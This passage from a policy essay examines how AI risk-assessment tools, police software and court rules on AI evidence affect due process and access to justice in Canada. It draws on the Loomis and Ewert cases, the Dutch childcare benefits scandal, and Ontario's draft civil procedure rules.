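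The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers that went into the scores and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports to include written warnings to the judge that the formula is secret, the scores describe groups, some studies have questioned how the tool classifies minorities, and nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population.

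Loomis had most of the due process rights on Thomas's list: notice of the score, a hearing, reasons and an appeal to the state's highest court. He could not see the formula, but Wisconsin could have insisted on access to it when it bought the software. The warnings are a weak substitute, because a judge who reads that a tool may be unfair to minorities still does not know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. The case therefore supports Thomas's advice at the 2019 symposium that buyers should ask whether a private manufacturer will disclose as much as a public one.

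*Ewert v. Canada* concerned a different fault. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences in federal prison, challenged five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess the risk of reoffending and other traits. Researchers had developed these older, non-AI tools on largely non-Indigenous populations. The prison service had not confirmed that they worked for Indigenous prisoners, although it had known since 2000 of concerns that they might not. In 2018 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken its statutory duty to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about prisoners was accurate.

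Ewert won without proving that the tools had overestimated anyone's risk. The Charter claims failed partly because the evidence did not show this, but the statute put the duty to check the tools on the institution, which had the data and money to do it. The ruling is the strongest Canadian support for Thomas's argument. Wisconsin's court responded to a similar lack of validation by requiring a warning, whereas Canada's found a breach of the law. *Ewert* also shows that disclosure is not enough, because the problem was a lack of testing rather than a secret formula.

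But in *Ewert* the Court only issued a declaration. It did not order the prison service to stop using the tools, and it ruled 18 years after the service first knew of the concern. The accuracy duty comes from the statute on federal prisons, so it does not cover bail courts or welfare offices.

The company kept its formula secret from Loomis. Silver and Christian think the position in Canada is different because of *May v. Ferndale Institution*, a 2005 decision in which the Supreme Court found that prisoners were entitled to the scoring details of a computerized security rating. The case supports their view, but they read it a little too broadly when they say it confirmed a right to proprietary software information. The rating tool belonged to the prison service, and the Court relied on a disclosure duty in the prison statute. Whether a private company could keep a trade secret from the defendant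 in a criminal trial would be a new question, and D'Andrea and Christian still treated it as open in 2025.

### Whether Canada should use the tools at all

Thomas does not call for a ban on risk assessment tools. "It's not inevitable that these tools will be introduced," he told Law Times in 2020, but any government that introduces them has to meet certain preconditions, including disclosure, due process protections and a design process that involves a wide range of people rather than a few developers behind closed doors. By this standard, a government that cannot meet the preconditions should not use the tools. Thomas expected that Canadian policymakers might be tempted, as the Americans were, to see the tools as a cure for systemic bias.

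Silver and Christian thought that the LCO had still moved too quickly to the question of how to use AI. They argued that transparency lets people see how a system reached a decision but does not protect them from having it imposed on them. They wanted a debate about why courts need AI before anyone wrote best practices for it. The criticism is fair as applied to the LCO's report, which has more on safeguards than on need, but less fair to Thomas, who said in the interview that the advice also covered whether Canada "should do it at all". The LCO later brought in Gideon Christian to co-write its 2025 paper on risk assessment. That paper describes a "difficult legal gauntlet" for the tools but also calls it only a matter of time before they enter the justice system, a more resigned view than Thomas took in 2020.

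In the same interview, Thomas said Canada was exploring AI in criminal justice but not yet using it. He was right about bail algorithms but wrong about the police. That September, researchers at the University of Toronto had published a study of Canadian police algorithms. According to Vice's *Police Across Canada Are Using Predictive Policing Algorithms, Report Finds*, Vancouver's police used machine learning to predict where break-ins might occur. Calgary's used Palantir's Gotham software to map links between people, including victims and witnesses. A 2014 draft privacy assessment by the Calgary force warned that Gotham could "present false associations between innocent individuals and criminal organizations". Thomas was probably thinking of the courts, the subject of the LCO's report, and he did mention police use in the interview the following April.

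By 2026 the remark was out of date for the courts as well. CBA National reported that courts and prosecutors were using AI to help with drafting. *AI & Policing* lists tools that police are using or exploring, including facial recognition, predictive policing, gunshot detection, social media monitoring and software that interprets DNA samples. But AI bail scores, which Thomas warned about most, were still not in use when D'Andrea and Christian wrote in April 2025.

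AI may also reach bail hearings through police reports. From August 2025 to January 2026, the RCMP tested a program called Draft One in eight British Columbia detachments, according to CP24's *RCMP’s use of AI could have consequences on Canadian justice system* (2026). It drafts police reports from the audio on officers' body cameras, and experts warned that its errors could have serious consequences in court. If a prosecutor's bail synopsis drew on such a report, a software error could help keep someone in jail. The defence would have no risk score to dispute and might not know that AI was involved. The public register and standardized assessments that the Law Commission of Ontario recommended in October 2026 would need to cover drafting software as well as tools that score people.

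## The argument that AI can widen or narrow access to justice

Thomas thinks AI could either widen or narrow access to justice. In a summary for a 2024 forum at Osgoode Hall Law School, which appears in York University's *AI & Legal Tech*, he wrote that many people believe AI can "crack the code of mass adjudication". Mass adjudication means deciding very large numbers of similar cases, such as benefit claims or visa applications. He attributes this hope to others and does not say how far he shares it.

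Thomas spoke more directly about the risks. In October 2023 he told Law360 that other jurisdictions had used discriminatory AI to assess people for welfare and housing. He said such systems "have the potential to make access to justice worse" because it is hard to identify their bias, find out how they work, take them to court and get a remedy. That June he had spoken at Harvard to the legal aid network that he and Fritsch addressed in 2019. The organizers listed him as Aneurin Thomas and put the talk in a session called "Technology as the problem?" He wrote in the abstract, published in the International Legal Aid Group's *The Challenges of Access to Justice* (2023), that experience suggests AI's harms fall disproportionately on low-income and otherwise marginalized people. These people are often the least able to pay a lawyer.

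The hope is reasonable, because a person who waits a year for a decision on a disability claim has poor access to justice even if the decision is fair. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a month and its staff can decide 5,000. If a program could safely approve 6,000 simple claims, the staff could decide the other 4,000 and start on the backlog. A program that also refused claims might clear the backlog even faster, but some people would give up after a wrong refusal. The federal visa model that Lindsay described is closer to the safer design, since it recommends only approvals.

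Thomas's 2024 session was about whether AI regulation was "materially advancing" access to justice and human rights for low-income and vulnerable communities. A law could require every ministry to list its AI systems and still fail this test if nobody on a low income could use the list to get a wrong decision reversed. Thomas noted that governments differ widely on whether and how their rules deal with enforcement and remedies. AIDA, for example, would not have given people harmed by AI a new right to sue.

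Thomas did not say how to measure progress. A fall in appeals could mean that the office made fewer mistakes or that fewer people knew they could object, so someone would have to check a sample of the refusals that nobody appealed as well as count the appeals.

### A benefits claimant's path to a remedy

Consider again the woman whose welfare payments stopped after a fraud-detection program flagged her file, but this time without the safeguards Thomas proposed.

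She first has to learn that the ministry used software, but her letter may say only that she failed to report income. Ontario has no compulsory register of government AI, and the caseworker who signed the letter may not know why the file came up for review.

If she does find out, she needs to know how the program works and what data it used. The ministry might give her the program's name and a general description of the data. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Consultation on proposals for Rules of Civil Procedure relating to evidence* (2025), a submission on AI evidence in civil courts, explains why this is too little. To assess a system, a challenger will probably also need to know where the data came from, when and how they were collected, and how they were labelled.

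She may then need an expert. The LCO listed questions that a challenger might have to raise, including whether the training data are biased, whether the risk factors are valid and whether the code accurately reflects complex government policies. Some are much harder than others. Suppose the welfare rules let her keep the first $200 she earns each month, but the software treats any earnings as a breach. A legal clinic worker who knows the rule could find that mistake in her file. But she would probably need a statistician and thousands of other people's files to show that biased investigations had distorted the training data.

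She also has to find a body that can help. In Ontario she would ask for an internal review and then appeal to the Social Benefits Tribunal, which can restore her payments. But its decision would cover only her case, and the program could keep flagging other people. To challenge the program itself, she would probably have to go to court or bring a human rights complaint.

If a claimant's benefit is $700 a month and an expert charges $7,000 for a report, the report costs as much as ten months of payments. If the same fault cut off 1,000 people, sharing one report would cost them $7 each. Few claimants could organize that themselves, so the Law Commission of Ontario had reason to fear that only the best-resourced litigants could challenge many AI-based decisions.

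But she may be able to win without examining the software. If her pay stubs show that she reported her income, the tribunal can restore her payments whatever the program did. So Thomas's point that automated decisions are hard to challenge applies more to faults in a whole system than to every individual mistake. It also applies to her case if the ministry relies on the program's score as evidence, or if the accusation is too vague for her to know what to disprove.

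### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Even a hearing may not produce a remedy. In the Netherlands, the tax authority falsely accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. The Dutch legal scholar Mies Westerveld described the results in an abstract that the International Legal Aid Group published for the 2023 conference. The tax authority wrongly reclaimed money and fined people. Some families lost their homes, and authorities took some young children into care. The accusations were also discriminatory. In 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that practically all the country's democratic institutions had failed, and the government resigned soon afterwards.

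The minister responsible for legal protection nevertheless said that the victims had had access to justice because they had gone to court, although they lost. The president of the highest administrative court publicly apologized for its "institutional blindness". A right of appeal can be nearly worthless if the court trusts the agency too much.

In another abstract for the conference, Jin Ho Verdonschot and colleagues explained that Dutch legal aid excluded problems that the government considered easy enough for people to handle alone. The scandal helped to show that many people could not. In 2021 the legal aid system began testing a "self-reliance certificate", which gave temporary help to people who could not manage alone but would otherwise have been excluded.

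Both abstracts discuss officials, courts and legal aid, but not how the authority chose whom to accuse. The case therefore supports Thomas's argument about remedies but is not evidence of how often software makes mistakes.

### Paying for the challenge

The LCO's October 2026 report on criminal justice proposed using legal aid to address the cost. According to So, it recommended that Ontario's Ministry of the Attorney General increase funding and other resources for Legal Aid Ontario so that defence lawyers could respond to AI evidence. It also recommended that Legal Aid Ontario create an AI Centre of Excellence. The centre would train lawyers, set standards for their competence in AI legal research and advocacy, carry out legal research and support test cases.

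A centre is a sensible way to share the cost of expertise. If police forces across the province used the same facial recognition program, one good study of its errors could help every accused person the program had identified. The funding matters too, because lawyers would still need time to apply the study to each client's case.

But both recommendations are for criminal cases, so they would not directly help the woman who lost her welfare payments. Legal Aid Ontario also funds community clinics that handle welfare appeals, and the centre could share its research with them, but the clinics would need their own money for experts. The LCO's answer is therefore incomplete, since welfare and housing were the examples Thomas gave in 2023.

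The Law Commission of Ontario also credits two Legal Aid Ontario employees with helping to write the issue papers and lists another on the advisory committee. Thomas himself used to run Legal Aid Ontario's policy work. These people know what a defence costs, but the ministry will still want to compare funding a new AI centre with spending the same money on ordinary legal aid.

### Ontario's draft rules on AI evidence

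In civil cases, the LCO has tried to reduce the disadvantage through the rules of court. In July 2025, an AI subcommittee of Ontario's Civil Rules Committee, chaired by Justice Peter Lauwers of the Court of Appeal, proposed rules for AI evidence. The LCO supported them but warned that a person without money could not afford to check whether an opponent's AI evidence was reliable. It also saw a risk that a richer party could have a poorer party's AI evidence excluded because the poorer party could not afford to defend it.

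The Law Commission of Ontario therefore asked for a rule that "the court will consider the impact on access to justice". A judge could rely on this rule to give an unrepresented person more time or to order fuller disclosure, but it would not provide money for an expert. The commission accepted that court rules alone could not solve the problem.

The LCO also pressed the subcommittee on bias. Lindsay (2025), in *AI and Bias*, objected that the consultation paper had not mentioned it. She reported Lauwers's view that bias was a concern but too complex to put in a rule yet, partly because nobody agreed on how to measure it. Lindsay replied that nobody agreed on how to measure validity and reliability either, yet the draft required proof of both. This is a good answer, and the subcommittee seems to have moved towards her position.

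*Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) described the amended draft in November. The committee had sent it to the Attorney General, and Lauwers expected revised text that month.

| | July 2025 proposal | Draft described in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a party says came from AI | The party must name the software and the categories of training data, and show that the output is valid and reliable | A court may require the party to identify the system, training data, inputs and prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability |
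| Bias | No mention | Sampling bias and discriminatory bias are priority concerns |
| Possible fakes | Inadmissible if believable and possibly fabricated, unless the party shows that its value as evidence exceeds its prejudicial effect | Presumed inadmissible once the court finds that it is undisclosed AI output |

A party could keep its prompts private, since they may reveal its legal strategy, but the judge could then refuse to admit the evidence. Lauwers gave the example of asking an AI to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The second wording is more likely to produce an unfavourable answer about the employee.

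The change from "must" to "may" could matter a great deal to people without lawyers because, if the final text keeps it, they may have to know that they can ask for disclosure. The presumption against undisclosed AI material could also harm honest people. The 2025 version covered evidence that AI had created or modified. If the new rule does the same, a tenant who used AI to sharpen a photograph of mould, and did not know to declare it, could lose the photograph as evidence. Wilbur does not mention the LCO's access-to-justice rule, which might have given a judge a reason to be lenient.

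The rules would apply only to civil courts, so they would not cover an appeal to the Social Benefits Tribunal. Some lawyers also doubted that Ontario needed the rules. Law Times' *Toronto lawyers' org questions need for proposed Ontario civil rules changes* reported concerns about how they would fit with existing guidelines and a separate overhaul of civil procedure. That overhaul may matter more than the rules to people who cannot afford a long case, but Semple (2026), in *Reforming the Rules of Civil Procedure in Ontario*, asks whether it will end "with a whimper".

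### AI help for people without a lawyer

Thomas talks mostly about AI that institutions use to make decisions about people, while more hopeful writers often have in mind AI that helps people with their own cases. Most of these people cannot get a lawyer, so they are not choosing between a lawyer and a chatbot. Laura Safdie of Thomson Reuters told a legal aid conference that more than 90% of civil legal needs go unrepresented, according to LawNext's *At the Inaugural AI for Legal Aid Summit, a Call to Arms* (2025). The need is real, though Safdie had a commercial interest in the solution because her company sells an AI legal assistant.

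A tool can be worse than a lawyer and still be useful. American courts hear huge numbers of consumer debt cases, and many defendants lose by default. At the 2024 Osgoode forum, Zach Zarnow and Andy Wirkus of the National Center for State Courts presented a bot that gives tailored information to people without lawyers in Philadelphia's Municipal Court. Even fairly basic information may prevent a default loss if it leads a defendant to respond on time.

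Legal aid organizations can also put a trained person between the AI and the client. Columbia Law School built a chatbot that helps paralegals at New York's Legal Aid Society support tenants facing eviction, in a city with more than 127,000 eviction cases a year, according to Columbia University's *AICoP* (2025). A paralegal may catch a wrong answer before a tenant relies on it.

People who use AI alone don't have that protection. Kathryn Manning, a lawyer on the Ontario subcommittee, told Wilbur that a small claims judge was seeing more AI-generated material, some of it better written than before but of doubtful accuracy. Lauwers said that invented citations and altered quotations were the most common AI problems on appeal. The Ontario Bar Association's *Amendments to Rules of Civil Procedure (O. Reg. 275/26)* (2026) explains that an Ontario regulation filed in August 2026 requires parties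 to certify that the quotations in their written arguments are accurate. The rule seems fair because people can still use AI as long as they check the quotations.

Other rules may keep useful tools from people. David Wiseman of the University of Ottawa and Julie Mathews of Community Legal Education Ontario studied "smart legal forms", online tools that help people complete legal documents. Regulators may treat a provider of these forms as practising law without a licence. Some regulators have created "sandboxes", which let providers try new services under supervision, but Wiseman and Mathews concluded that these were not producing forms for the people who most needed them. In their abstract, which is in the same York University collection as Thomas's, they propose rules that reflect each tool's risk and the need for access, along with direct support for developers.

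This objection does little to weaken the case for the laws Thomas wants, because a public register and impact assessments for government systems would not stop a charity from offering a legal form. It applies more strongly to the rules on who may practise law. Thomas's 2024 test would also count against those rules if they left low-income people with no help.

Cheap AI can also make justice less affordable for the other side in a dispute. Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce* warns of "agentic flooding", in which automated legal demands overwhelm a separating spouse and drive up legal fees. For example, one spouse's software might send 40 demands a week while the other spouse pays a lawyer to answer them.

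People also benefit unequally from the same technology. Representing Yourself Canada's *A Digital Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* argues that people without lawyers, and the legal aid clinics some of them use, generally cannot get the expensive AI tools that are increasingly common in the legal profession. Free chatbots have narrowed that gap, but users still have to recognize a bad answer. An analysis in Law360 cites a 2020 Legal Aid British Columbia survey in which low-income and vulnerable communities found online resources less effective. The survey predates ChatGPT, and a chatbot that answers questions in plain language may work better for these communities than a website. However, Law360 reported that Amy Salyzyn, a speaker at the LCO's 2023 webinar, said that especially vulnerable people need a human lawyer.

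Thomas's remarks only partly answer the case for AI help. He came closest in the 2023 interview, when he said court technology can "improve" or "frustrate" access to justice, depending on how courts introduce it. People need notice of the changes and need to understand how the technology works and can benefit them. Law360 gave the example of an Alberta appeal that the court considered abandoned after a law firm failed to use the court's electronic filing system. The court cautiously reinstated the appeal, but a person without a lawyer could easily make the same mistake.

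Thomas's advice is sound for a filing system, but it does not settle whether a tenant facing eviction is better off with an unreliable chatbot than with no help. Researchers could test this by comparing how many tenants respond on time and keep their homes when they use the chatbot and when they have no help.
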